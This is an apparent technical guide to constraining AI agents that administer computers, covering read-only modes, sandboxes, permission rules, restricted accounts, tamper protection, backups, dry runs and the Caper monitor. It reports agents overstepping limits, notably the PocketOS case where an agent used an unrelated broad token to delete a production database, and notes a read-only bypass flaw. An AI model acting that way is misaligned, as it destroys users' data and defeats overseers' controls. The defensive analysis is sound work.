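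The same study also shows that a test can easily overstate how well a model judges scripts. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, given 400 scripts without further information, scored 100% at deciding whether each was secure. But every script was insecure, so a model could get full marks by always giving the same answer, and the test couldn't reveal false positives. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly identified none of the rules that the scripts broke.

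### Reading the laptop's commands

A PowerShell filter could still borrow CARE's method of scoring the operation and its target separately. The language helps here, because its commands begin with a verb. `Get` usually means reading, while `Remove`, `Stop` and `Format` announce a change. This is only a convention, and the author of a script can name a function `Get-Report` and have it delete files. For the built-in commands in the laptop repair, however, the verb is a fair guide:

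| Step | Likely command | Clear from the text | Missing from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List what takes up disk space | `Get-ChildItem` | It only reads | – |
| 2. List the running processes | `Get-Process` | It only reads | – |
| 3. Delete old temporary files | `Remove-Item` with a folder | It deletes, and where | Whether someone needs the files |
| 4. Stop one process | `Stop-Process -Id 4120` | It stops a program | Which program, and what it is doing |
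| 5. Turn off real-time virus protection | `Set-MpPreference` with an option | Which protection it changes | – |
| 6. Format a second drive | `Format-Volume` with a drive letter | It erases a drive | What is on the drive |

The filter has enough information to allow steps 1 and 2 and deny steps 5 and 6. For step 5, it must check the option as well as the command's name, because `Set-MpPreference` also schedules virus scans.

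Steps 3 and 4 need facts from the laptop. For step 4, the tool can look up the process's name before it returns a verdict and include the name in the question to the user, who can't judge a process by its number.

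## Read-only modes and restricted accounts

A dangerous command that slips past a text filter does little damage if it runs in a session that can't change anything. Many tools therefore offer a read-only mode for diagnosis, but the name covers four quite different arrangements:

| What makes the session read-only | What enforces it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions tell it only to look | Nothing outside the model | Any change the model decides to make |
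| The tool runs only commands that it judges to be reads | A program or a second model that examines each command | Changes that the check mistakes for reads |
| A sandbox refuses writes | The operating system | Changes outside the sandbox, for example in a connected online service |
| The account has no right to change anything | The operating system, or the service that the account belongs to | Anything the account can read, including secrets |

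Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, divides controls similarly and treats instructions as the only advisory ones. In Lim and Neo's tests, agents sometimes made changes when the user had only asked questions.

Suppose a user asks why the laptop is slow, and the model tries to stop a process. If the model's instructions are the only safeguard against changes, nothing blocks the command and the process stops. A command check should refuse `Stop-Process` or ask the user first, because it isn't a read-only command. A sandbox may or may not block it, depending on its design, because stopping a process doesn't write a file. An administrator should test such actions separately before relying on a sandbox designed to protect files.

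The account's rights may not help much either, because an ordinary Windows account isn't read-only. Without administrator rights, the agent can't turn off the virus scanner or format a drive (steps 5 and 6 of the laptop repair). But it can still delete the user's files and close the user's programs, which may be all that steps 3 and 4 involve. A read-only account has to be a separate one, with permission to view the user's files but not to change them.

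### Reads that write and reads that leak

Some commands that look read-only can change the system. On Linux, `find` searches for files, but with `-delete` it also deletes the files it finds. Similarly, `ls` lists a folder's contents, but `ls > out.txt` writes that list to `out.txt` and overwrites anything already there.

Claude Code treats a built-in set of Bash commands, including `ls` and `find`, as read-only and normally runs them without prompting for approval. Anthropic documents many exceptions. In Manual mode, where a person reviews most actions, Claude Code requires approval before `find` deletes files or runs another program. It also checks where a command saves its output and requires approval for any command it can't parse.

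Read-only checks are hard to get right. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) records a flaw that let commands bypass Claude Code's read-only check. Version 1.0.93 fixed the flaw.

A read-only command can still expose secrets. On Linux, `ps` lists running processes, and one of its options also displays their environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens. On Windows, opening a file on a network share can send the user's credentials to the computer hosting the share. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before running either kind of command.

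Anything an agent reads goes to its model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, and may be logged. A read-only mode therefore needs to limit reading too. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a setting for Codex, the company's coding agent, that makes chosen files unreadable. Claude Code has similar rules, but they don't cover every program that can open a file, so Anthropic recommends its sandbox when a restriction must be enforced for every program.

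### Codex: a limit in the operating system

OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 describes three sandbox modes for Codex:

| Mode | What Codex may do without approval |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Inspect files |
| `workspace-write` | Also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | Work without any sandbox |

Whether a read-only Codex session can make edits depends on a separate setting that controls when Codex asks for permission. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a read-only session with approvals set to "on-request" can still make an edit if someone agrees to it. With approvals set to "never", Codex can only read files and can't ask to do more. The "never" setting suits an unattended diagnosis, while "on-request" suits a technician who may want to go on to a repair.

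The operating system enforces the sandbox, using different mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so the sandbox blocks a forbidden write even if it comes from a saved script that a text filter never checked.

Codex recommends read-only mode when it opens a folder without version control. Folders that hold a computer's settings are rarely under version control, so read-only mode would make sense as a default for administrators too.

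Local Codex sessions also start with network access off. This matters because a program can delete a record in an online service without changing any local files. Apps connected to Codex need a different control. Codex always asks for approval before an app's tool takes an action that the tool's developer has labelled destructive, so this protection depends on developers labelling actions correctly.

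Individual users can loosen these settings unless their organisation prevents it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the company's own configuration, which permits the first two modes and excludes full access. A company that wanted an agent only for diagnosis could go further and permit just `read-only`.

### Claude Code: plan mode and permission rules

Plan mode in Claude Code lets the agent explore and write a plan, and normally blocks file edits until the user approves it. It isn't strictly read-only, because the agent can still run shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that an automatic reviewer judges these commands by default, where that feature is available. Otherwise, the user has to approve any command outside the built-in read-only set.

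A request to stop a process during planning would therefore go to a second model or to the user, and either might approve it. Protection is weaker still in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, because edits are no longer blocked during planning and neither the second model nor the user checks most commands.

Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a simpler method, used by another coding assistant: the mode removes the tools for editing files and running terminal commands, so there is no command to judge. But it keeps every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services, apparently including any that can close a support ticket or restart a server.

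Administrators can also write their own permission rules for Claude Code, including rules for PowerShell. Deny rules take precedence, as in the arrangement Chen and Lin describe, and ask rules override allow rules. A more specific rule gets no priority, so someone who denies `Restart-Service` altogether can't add an exception for one harmless service. They can instead leave the command off the deny list, allow the exact command for that service, and choose the `dontAsk` mode, which refuses anything that would otherwise need approval.

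Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command isn't a security boundary around the program it names. Soldani, who checked the product's documentation in November 2026, adds that an installed extension can override a deny rule on a computer that no organisation manages.

Soldani also notes that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run natively on Windows. An agent that repairs a Windows laptop through PowerShell therefore depends on the command checks and its account's rights, so the choice of account matters more.

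### Role levels in response consoles

Security teams already use roles to limit what people can do on a remote computer. An analyst responding to an alert can open a remote shell through a response console, such as CrowdStrike's Real Time Response or Microsoft Defender's live response. The analyst's role determines which commands the console accepts. An AI agent that signs in with the same role gets the same limits.

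*RTR using Falcon Crowdstrike* (2020), a blog guide, lists three roles for CrowdStrike's console. A Read Only Analyst can inspect a computer, an Active Responder can also change it, and an Administrator can create custom scripts as well. The exact commands may have changed since then, but CrowdStrike's current documentation still refers to active responders and administrators. Microsoft divides its commands into basic and advanced.

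| Action | CrowdStrike | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect files and processes | All three roles | Basic |
| Copy a file from the computer | Active Responder or Administrator | Basic |
| Change the computer | Active Responder or Administrator | Advanced |
| Run a saved script | Administrator; Active Responder for some scripts | Advanced |

CrowdStrike restricts file copying more than Microsoft does. Microsoft's *Create and manage roles for role-based access control* includes downloads in the basic permission, alongside commands it describes as read-only. CrowdStrike's approach seems better for an AI agent, since a copied file may contain passwords or personal documents, and Microsoft allows downloads of up to 3 GB.

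Saved scripts need particular care because a script can do things that the console has no command for. CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin* describes three settings for who may use one:

- **Private:** only the person who uploaded it
- **Group:** all Real Time Response administrators
- **Public:** all active responders and administrators

Cisco's *CrowdStrike Run Real Time Response Script*, which documents a ready-made automation step, states that the command for running scripts needs administrative permission. CrowdStrike's own rule for public scripts is less strict, so a company that connects an agent through Cisco's product may have to give the agent a more powerful role than the script requires.

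In Microsoft's console, an analyst with advanced permission can run any script from a shared library. Uploading a script during a session requires a further permission, "Manage Security Settings", but uploading one through the separate library page does not. An organisation should therefore check who can reach that page, because anyone who can add scripts there affects what every advanced user can run.

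Microsoft's console also blocks unsigned PowerShell scripts unless the organisation turns on a setting that allows them. New AI-generated scripts are unsigned, and having a reviewer read and sign each one would be safer than turning the setting on for everyone. A signature shows who approved the script and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the script is safe. Microsoft checks signatures only for PowerShell, so the setting doesn't block unsigned Bash scripts on Mac and Linux computers.

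### Narrowing an administrator on Windows and Linux

Many repairs need only some administrator rights. Windows has a feature called Just Enough Administration (JEA) that gives the user a PowerShell session limited to a short list of commands.

An administrator sets up JEA with two files. One defines a role by listing its commands and the arguments each one accepts. The other assigns roles to users and sets the conditions of the session. The permitted commands usually run under a temporary account with administrator rights, so the user doesn't need those rights.

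A typical JEA session also blocks scripting. The user can run the listed commands but can't define variables or functions or write loops. An agent that normally writes whole scripts would have to send its commands one at a time.

ConstrainedLanguage mode sounds similar but is less restrictive. It allows ordinary scripts but blocks most direct use of .NET, the programming framework PowerShell runs on. This removes many tools attackers rely on, but it doesn't make a session read-only. `Remove-Item` still deletes any file the account is allowed to delete.

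ConstrainedLanguage mode is mainly useful together with application control, which allows only software that meets an organisation's rules, such as a requirement for a trusted publisher's signature. Under Windows's App Control for Business, PowerShell runs trusted scripts normally and restricts others to ConstrainedLanguage mode. A newly generated script would usually be restricted, but it could still do damage with ordinary commands if the account running it had enough rights.

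On Linux, the usual tool is `sudo`, which runs a command with the rights of another account, normally the all-powerful root account. Many administrators may use `sudo` for any command, but a rule can be much narrower:

`diag ALL=(root) /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx.service`

This line allows the account `diag` to restart one web server as root. The rule specifies the command's arguments, so `sudo` rejects the same command for any other service. Ordinary users can already list services, so the account needs no rule for that.

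| Method | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| JEA | The commands and arguments in a session | Anything that a listed command can do as administrator |
| ConstrainedLanguage mode | The programming features that a script can use | Ordinary commands, including deletion |
| Application control | The programs and scripts that Windows trusts | Harmful use of trusted programs |
| A narrow `sudo` rule | The commands that an account can run as root | Anything that a listed command can do as root |

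With JEA and `sudo`, which commands are on the allowed list matters more than how many. Allowing even one program that can start other programs may restore all the rights the list was meant to withhold. Allowing a script that the restricted account can edit carries the same risk, because any commands added to the script would run with administrator rights.

None of these methods restricts an agent that has another, unrestricted way to access the system. For example, an agent that can also open a normal PowerShell window as an administrator can bypass the JEA session.

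### A diagnostic role for the slow laptop

Suppose a company gives its support agent a JEA role that can list services and restart one of them, Windows Search. This service indexes files so that users can find them quickly, and it sometimes slows a computer while it works. The central part of the role file would be:

```powershell
VisibleCmdlets = @(
    'Get-Service',
    @{
        Name       = 'Restart-Service'
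        Parameters = @{ Name = 'Name'; ValidateSet = 'WSearch' }
    }
)
```

| Part of the file | What it does |
|---|---|
| `VisibleCmdlets` | Begins the list of permitted commands |
| `'Get-Service'` | Permits listing services, with any of the command's options |
| `Name = 'Restart-Service'` | Permits the command that restarts a service |
| `Parameters = @{ Name = 'Name' …` | Limits that command to one parameter, the service's name |
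| `ValidateSet = 'WSearch'` | Accepts only the short name of Windows Search |

The model could now ask to restart the virus scanner's service, but PowerShell would reject the name before anything happened. The original six steps fare as follows:

| Step | Command | Result | Is this the right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List what takes up disk space | `Get-ChildItem` | Refused | No, the agent needs this information |
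| 2. List the running processes | `Get-Process` | Refused | No, for the same reason |
| 3. Delete old temporary files | `Remove-Item` | Refused | Yes, until someone approves the deletion |
| 4. Stop one process | `Stop-Process` | Refused | Yes, until someone approves it |
| 5. Turn off real-time virus protection | `Set-MpPreference` | Refused | Yes |
| 6. Format a second drive | `Format-Volume` | Refused | Yes |

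The role prevents every harmful step, but also the diagnosis. The agent can see that Windows Search is running, but not that the disk is nearly full. It might then restart the service because that is the only repair the role allows. An overly narrow role can therefore lead to a pointless change as well as a failed repair.

Adding `Get-Process` would fix step 2. Adding `Get-ChildItem` for step 1 is riskier. Commands in a JEA session usually run with administrator rights, so the agent could list the private folders of everyone who uses the laptop. A small custom function that returns only the size of each main folder would be enough for step 1 and reveal much less.

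The role isn't read-only, because it allows the agent to restart a service, which interrupts whatever depends on it. The company could define one role for the listing commands and another for the restart, and give the agent the second role only after a diagnosis points to Windows Search.

JEA is also harder to set up on laptops and desktops because it relies on PowerShell's remote-connection feature, which Windows leaves off by default on those machines. The company would have to turn the feature on and secure it first, so JEA is easier to justify on servers, where the feature is usually already on.

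### Moving from reading to writing

A diagnosis often ends with a proposed change that the agent needs additional rights to make. The simplest approach is to grant those rights from the start and tell the agent to use them only when necessary, but this again relies on the agent following instructions. The PocketOS incident, in which the agent reportedly used a token with far broader rights than its task required, shows the risk of leaving powerful credentials where an agent can use them.

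It is safer to use separate credentials and keep the powerful ones away from the model. For step 3 of the laptop repair, the process could look like this:

1. The agent measures disk use with a read-only account.
2. It writes a script that names the exact folders and the minimum age of the files to delete.
3. A person approves that script.
4. A separate program runs the approved script under an account that can delete files in those folders.
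5. The agent measures disk use again with the read-only account.

The agent never holds the second account's password, so it can't use that account for anything else. The program should also confirm that the script hasn't changed since the approval.

ICONICS, which makes industrial software, recommends much the same order in *Using PowerShell with an AI Agent*. The agent should read the current settings, write a script for review, and check the result afterward. ICONICS also advises confirming that the agent is connected to the intended machine before it changes anything, and suggests signing it in with only the permissions the task requires. The guidance reports no tests of how much these practices help.

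Codex's cloud version makes secrets such as access tokens available while a program sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work. The agent can use software installed during setup without having access to the password for the source it came from.

When the agent or its operator needs stronger rights directly, temporary elevation can grant them for a limited period. Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management, for example, lets a user activate an administrator role for a set number of hours, and an organisation can require a written reason or a second person's approval.

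The time limit on elevated access should be close to the length of the job. If a deletion takes 2 minutes and the access lasts an hour, the agent could make a mistake with administrator rights during the other 58 minutes. Limiting the permitted commands is still useful during that hour, because a time limit alone allows unplanned deletions as well as planned ones.

When temporary administrator access expires, a script that is already running generally keeps its administrator rights. On Linux, `sudo` usually doesn't require the password again for several minutes, so later commands in the same session may run as root without another prompt. Running `sudo -k` ends this period early. In Microsoft's response console, cancelling a command stops it only in the analyst's browser, so a change may continue on the computer itself.

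A tool may also fail to return to read-only mode after the approved work. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the program leaves plan mode and stays in the mode the user selected. One option leaves later decisions to the automatic reviewer, while another requires the user to approve each edit. The user has to switch back to plan mode to make the session read-only again, or nearly so. A support tool for administrators would do better to switch back automatically after each approved script and require a new approval for the next one.

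## Protecting disks, data and security software on the target

Some repairs need administrator rights, and an approved script can still contain a mistake. Protections on the target help in these cases because they work regardless of who wrote the command. Security software can lock its own settings, and a storage system can block a deletion, delay it or keep a copy that the script can't reach.

### The settings that Defender locks

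Windows comes with a virus scanner, Microsoft Defender Antivirus. Its tamper protection feature locks the scanner's most important settings. According to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, the following stay on:

- real-time protection, along with virus and threat protection in general
- monitoring of programs for suspicious behaviour
- scanning of downloaded files and of archives, such as ZIP files
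- cloud protection, which checks files against Microsoft's online service
- updates to the scanner's information about threats
- automatic action against any threat it finds
- notifications to the user

On a computer that an organisation manages with Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security service for businesses, only the security team can turn off tamper protection. Administrator rights on the computer are not enough. Microsoft says Windows also ignores changes to the settings locked by tamper protection if they are made through Group Policy, an older system for managing many computers.

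Tamper Protection is less strict on a home computer. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains that an administrator can still change the settings in the Windows Security app, but other apps can't. The feature is on by default.

Microsoft warns that a blocked change may look successful, and says this is to avoid breaking the programs that companies use to manage their computers. Similarly, tamper protection logs attempts to change the settings through the registry, the Windows settings database, but returns no errors. An agent could therefore tell the user that it has turned off the scanner when the scanner is still running. To check, it should run `Get-MpComputerStatus` and read `RealTimeProtectionEnabled`.

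Blocked attempts to tamper with security software also raise alerts. Microsoft tells security teams that tampering usually indicates a larger attack, so an agent trying only to speed up a laptop may look like an intruder and trigger an investigation.

### How to change a locked setting

When a technician has a good reason to change a locked setting, Microsoft recommends troubleshooting mode. Someone with permission to manage security settings turns it on for a single device in Defender's online portal, and it can take up to 15 minutes to start. A local administrator can then change most of the locked settings, but can't turn off the antivirus program altogether or uninstall it.

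Troubleshooting mode ends after 4 hours, and Defender then automatically restores the earlier settings. A device can spend at most 8 hours a day in this mode. Defender records the settings at the start and just before the end, and notifies the user both times.

During those hours, however, an agent with administrator rights on the laptop can do anything the technician can. It would be safer to pause the agent or move it to a read-only account first.

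Tamper protection has several other limits:

- **It doesn't cover every protection.** The list contains antivirus settings but not, for example, the Windows firewall.
- **It covers exclusions only on some devices.** An exclusion tells the scanner to skip a file or folder, and a broad one can do almost as much harm as turning the scanner off. Tamper protection can lock exclusions if the organisation manages the device through Intune alone or through Configuration Manager alone, another Microsoft management tool.
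- **It depends on the management account.** Intune can exempt selected devices, and the Defender portal can turn the feature off for a whole organisation. An agent with those rights could remove the lock everywhere.
- **Attackers can sometimes defeat it.** Microsoft has an alert for bypasses of tamper protection.

Microsoft's *Protect macOS security settings with tamper protection* describes a Mac version of this feature that also helps prevent unauthorised removal of Defender. ThreatDown, a competing security product, requires a password to stop its service on a Windows computer if the organisation has enabled tamper protection. The password is in the product's management console. If a technician copies it into a script or text file on the laptop, an agent that reads the file can use it too.

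### Refusals and deletion locks

Operating systems block a few especially destructive commands. On most Linux machines, the deletion command `rm` won't delete the root directory, the folder that contains everything else, unless the user adds an override option. Windows won't format the drive it is running from.

These refusals are narrow. The one in `rm` doesn't protect the folders inside the root directory, so a script can still delete every user's documents. Windows lets an administrator format any other drive, however valuable its contents.

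Cloud providers let customers choose what to protect. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, an administrator can put a delete lock on a resource such as a database server. Nobody can then delete the server until someone removes the lock. The lock doesn't protect the records in the server, so a command that empties a table still works. Amazon's managed databases have a similar setting to prevent deletion.

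When a lock blocks a mistaken command, the lock must be removed before the command can run. A person would probably stop to think before removing it, but an agent may treat the refusal as another error to fix and remove the lock itself. The account the agent uses should therefore have no permission to manage locks.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes booking and customer-record software for car-rental companies. It kept its database with the cloud provider Railway, on a volume, a unit of online storage that works like a disk. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

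Crane describes the following sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing.
2. The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume.
3. It searched for an API token, a piece of text that a program presents instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
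4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation afterwards, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the written rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible but false explanation. But Ji and colleagues also observed the behavior it described, guessing a target and acting on the guess, in their tests.

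Railway's response came from an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the request itself but differ on the token and the backups:

| | Crane, the day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token had full rights, and nothing warned PocketOS of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
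| Confirmation | The API asked for none | The API deleted volumes at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| The backups | They were on the same volume and disappeared with it; the latest usable one was three months old | The request made them look unavailable, but Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site |
| Recovery | Railway had given no answer after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

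Each side is partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens restricted to one workspace or one environment, such as staging. But Railway describes limits on what a token can do only for OAuth, a method for apps that act on a user's behalf. PocketOS could apparently have restricted its token to one environment, but not to managing domains.

### What PocketOS lost

Early reports described the loss as permanent. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that the records from the three months since the last usable backup were gone. She also wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live systems rather than in a test environment. This may be a difference in wording, because a task in staging can still reach live systems if the agent has a token that works there.

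The first claim became outdated when Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, confirming the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes.

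Those 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane made contact, not when the agent deleted the volume. In the meantime, customers were arriving at rental companies on a Saturday morning, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Little or no data appears to have been permanently lost, but the interruption was serious.

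Another customer had lost a volume in this way before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong production volume through the same API on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour safeguard applied only to the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups. Customers therefore shouldn't count on a provider's internal copies, even though these rescued PocketOS.

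### What Railway changed

In August 2025, Railway announced a way to recover deleted volumes (Railway, 2025). After the PocketOS incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that the backups now have a delay too.

A program that delays deletion marks the volume and sets a time to erase it, instead of erasing it at once. The owner can cancel until that time. The delay works equally well whether the request comes from a person, an attacker or an agent, and the program doesn't need to judge whether it is sensible.

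A 48-hour recovery window helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes because his customers depended on the database. If an agent deleted an archive that people open once a month, the 48 hours might pass before anyone noticed.

A delay also covers only the operations its designers included. In May, after the change, a customer accidentally replaced a production volume. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) records the reply in Railway's forum that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period and its owner receives a link to restore it, but a wiped volume has "no path forward". Railway's *Backups* still states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, by another customer, tlonny, asked about this danger well before the PocketOS incident.

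Abdelwahab is therefore too confident when he writes that every action on Railway can be undone. He also points to Guardrails, a feature that lets a team's administrators forbid certain actions. At the time, its only two policies dealt with exposing services to the internet, not with deleting data.

### Backups that the same credential can't delete

A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the same mistake can't also delete the backup. Storing it on another disk isn't enough if the same token can be used to delete both the original and the copy.

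Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide to protecting a common type of database, compares three methods:

| Method | What it restores | After someone deletes the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Volume backup | The state at the last daily, weekly or monthly copy | Not dependable |
| Point-in-time recovery | The state at any chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks | Not dependable |
| Exported copy, kept off-site | The state when the owner made the copy | Survives |

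Point-in-time recovery is the most convenient option after a bad change to the records, because the owner can restore the data to the minute before the change. The restored data goes into a new database while the old one keeps running, so the owner can compare the two. But according to the guide, only off-site exports survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project.

The guide's own example of an off-site export is less convincing. A program copies the database every night to a storage area the owner creates in the same project. The guide says this copy survives anything that happens to the project, but a token with rights to the whole project might delete both. The guide also suggests that the program could delete old copies, which would require its key to have deletion rights. The guide's alternative, storage outside Railway, is safer as long as the agent can't read the keys.

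Some providers store backups separately from the original volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps them in a vault and can restore them to a new volume if the original is lost. An organisation should still check which accounts can delete backups from the vault.

The owner also needs to know that the backup works. Railway's guide recommends restoring a copy to a scratch database, comparing each table's row count with the original, and recording how long the restoration took and how old the copy was. For example, a 2-hour restoration from a 20-hour-old copy would mean 2 hours without the database and 20 hours of lost records.

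### Replaying the deletion with each protection

Suppose that PocketOS had had just one of these protections and that the agent had sent the same request:

| Protection | What would have happened | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to staging | Railway's system would have refused to delete the production volume | Prevented |
| Confirmation by a person | The request would have waited for an answer | Prevented, if the person recognised the volume |
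| A 48-hour delay | PocketOS could have restored the volume itself | Data loss prevented; interruption reduced |
| A separate nightly backup | PocketOS would have restored the previous night's copy | Reduced to less than a day's records |

The narrow token gives the cleanest result, but only if it limits the type of action. PocketOS used the token to manage domains, possibly including those of its live service. A token limited to the production environment would have suited that job but might still have let the agent delete the production volume. A token that only allowed domain changes would have prevented the deletion in either environment.

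Limits on people's access don't necessarily apply to tokens. Railway lets a team limit which projects its members can open, but doing so doesn't change what a workspace token can reach.

Crane suggests confirming deletions by having the user type the volume's name or give approval by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't have been enough, since an agent can do that. A message to a person's phone would have been much better, especially if Railway's system had generated it and identified the volume as holding production data. If the agent had written the message, it might have repeated its mistake and described the volume as part of staging.

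The delay would have spared PocketOS most of the 30-hour wait, because its staff could have cancelled the deletion without help. The database would probably still have been unavailable briefly.

A separate backup would have done the least to prevent the accident, but it protects against the most kinds of data loss, including a wiped volume, a failed disk and the provider shutting down. An organisation that can adopt only two of the four protections should probably choose the narrow token and the separate backup, because the token stops many mistakes before they cause an interruption and the backup limits the damage from the rest.

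### Steps 5 and 6 on the laptop

Tamper protection should stop the agent from turning off the virus scanner's real-time protection (step 5), even if the text filter misses the command and the agent has administrator rights. The agent should then check the scanner's status and tell the user that protection is still on. It shouldn't look for another way to turn the protection off.

The scanner may still be slowing the laptop. To check, the security team can turn on troubleshooting mode and have a technician measure the laptop's speed with different settings. Microsoft lists performance problems among the mode's uses. If one folder is causing the delay, the team can exclude it through Intune without turning off tamper protection.

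Step 6, formatting the second drive, has no equivalent lock. Windows protects only the drive it runs from, and formatting has no 48-hour delay and leaves nothing in the recycle bin. If the agent has administrator rights, a backup is the only remaining protection on this list.

People often keep their backups on a second drive. If the format command erased that drive, it would destroy the copies rather than the originals, and the owner might not notice until the main drive failed. The owner can guard against this by unplugging the drive between backups, or by keeping another copy in an online service whose password isn't stored on the laptop.

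## Testing the script's effects before making them permanent

Backups limit the damage after a script goes wrong, but an administrator would rather know beforehand what it will do. A dry run can show this without changing anything, while a trial run makes the changes somewhere they can be discarded.

### Dry runs in PowerShell

Many PowerShell commands accept the option `-WhatIf`, which describes each change instead of making it. For step 3 of the laptop repair, the agent could run:

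`Remove-Item C:\Temp\* -WhatIf`

PowerShell then prints a line like this for every file that the command would delete:

`What if: Performing the operation "Remove File" on target "C:\Temp\setup.log".`

The list gives the user something specific to approve. The option also helps with step 4, because the preview for `Stop-Process` includes the process's name as well as its number. It helps less with step 6, because the preview would identify the drive but not list the files on it.

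PowerShell can't work out these previews by itself. Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, explains that the author of a command has to place a check around each change. In a function that deletes a file, the check looks like this:

```powershell
if ($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess($file.Name)) {
    $file.Delete()
}
```

With `-WhatIf`, `ShouldProcess` prints the description and returns "false", so PowerShell skips the deletion.

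A dry run can make real changes if the script's author leaves out the check. MCPmag's *PowerShell Pipeline* (2015) points out that declaring support for `-WhatIf` in a function doesn't implement it. PowerShell will accept the option, but a line such as `$file.Delete()` outside the check still deletes the file.

A dry run can also fail even when every script module is written correctly. Script modules are packages of PowerShell functions, and PowerShell doesn't pass the `-WhatIf` setting from one script module to another. Two modules may therefore preview changes correctly when tested separately, but make real changes during a dry run when one calls the other. Marquette considers this very dangerous and recommends passing the setting explicitly in every call. External programs, such as the disk tool `diskpart`, ignore the setting.

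These weaknesses matter more for generated scripts because the model that writes a function also writes its preview. A tool can reduce the risk by doing the dry run under an account without permission to make the changes. A missing check then usually produces an error message instead of a deletion.

### Previews in Ansible and Terraform

Ansible configures many machines from a written list of tasks, called a playbook. Each task uses a module, a piece of code for one kind of job, such as editing a settings file. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that support "check mode" report the changes they would have made, while the others do nothing and report nothing. That is safer than PowerShell's behaviour, but the preview may leave out the most dangerous task without any sign that something is missing. A playbook's author can also mark a task to run for real even in check mode.

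Ansible's module for shell commands only partially supports previews because, according to the documentation, the command could be anything. The author can name a file that the command creates or removes, and Ansible uses the file's presence to predict whether the command would run, but it can't predict what else the command would do. Commands written by a model are therefore among the hardest to preview this way.

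HashiCorp's Terraform manages cloud resources such as servers and databases. An administrator describes the resources they want, and `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy to match the description. It compares the description with Terraform's own records and with the current state reported by the cloud provider, according to phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command*. Some values, such as a new server's address, are unknown until Terraform makes the change.

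Terraform can also save the plan to a file. When that file is applied, Terraform performs only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp. Without a saved file, `terraform apply` normally calculates a new plan and asks for approval of that one, according to HashiCorp's reference page for the command. An automated system should therefore apply the saved file, so that it makes the changes the administrator approved.

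| Tool | What calculates the preview | What happens without support |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell's `-WhatIf` | Code in each command | The change may take place |
| Ansible's check mode | Code in each module | The task is missing from the preview |
| Terraform's plan | Terraform, from its records and the provider's answers | Changes made outside Terraform's description don't appear |

Dry runs also work poorly for scripts whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a script unpacks an archive and then deletes every file that the archive replaced. A dry run doesn't unpack the archive, so no files are replaced and it lists none for deletion. Ansible's documentation warns of this problem.

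### How Caper tests a command

Caper, which Wu and colleagues built for coding agents, avoids these gaps by really running the command. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. For every shell command that the agent proposes, Caper goes through the same steps:

1. It takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the container's files.
2. It runs the command with networking off and with limits on time, memory and the number of processes. The command's output stays hidden from the agent.
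3. While the command runs, Caper records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer.
4. It reduces this record to a short effects report.
5. An automatic reviewer reads the report with the user's request, the conversation and the command, and answers "allow" or "block".
6. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

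The command runs only once, so the approved result can't differ from the tested one. A dry run can't guarantee this, because new files may appear between the preview and the real deletion.

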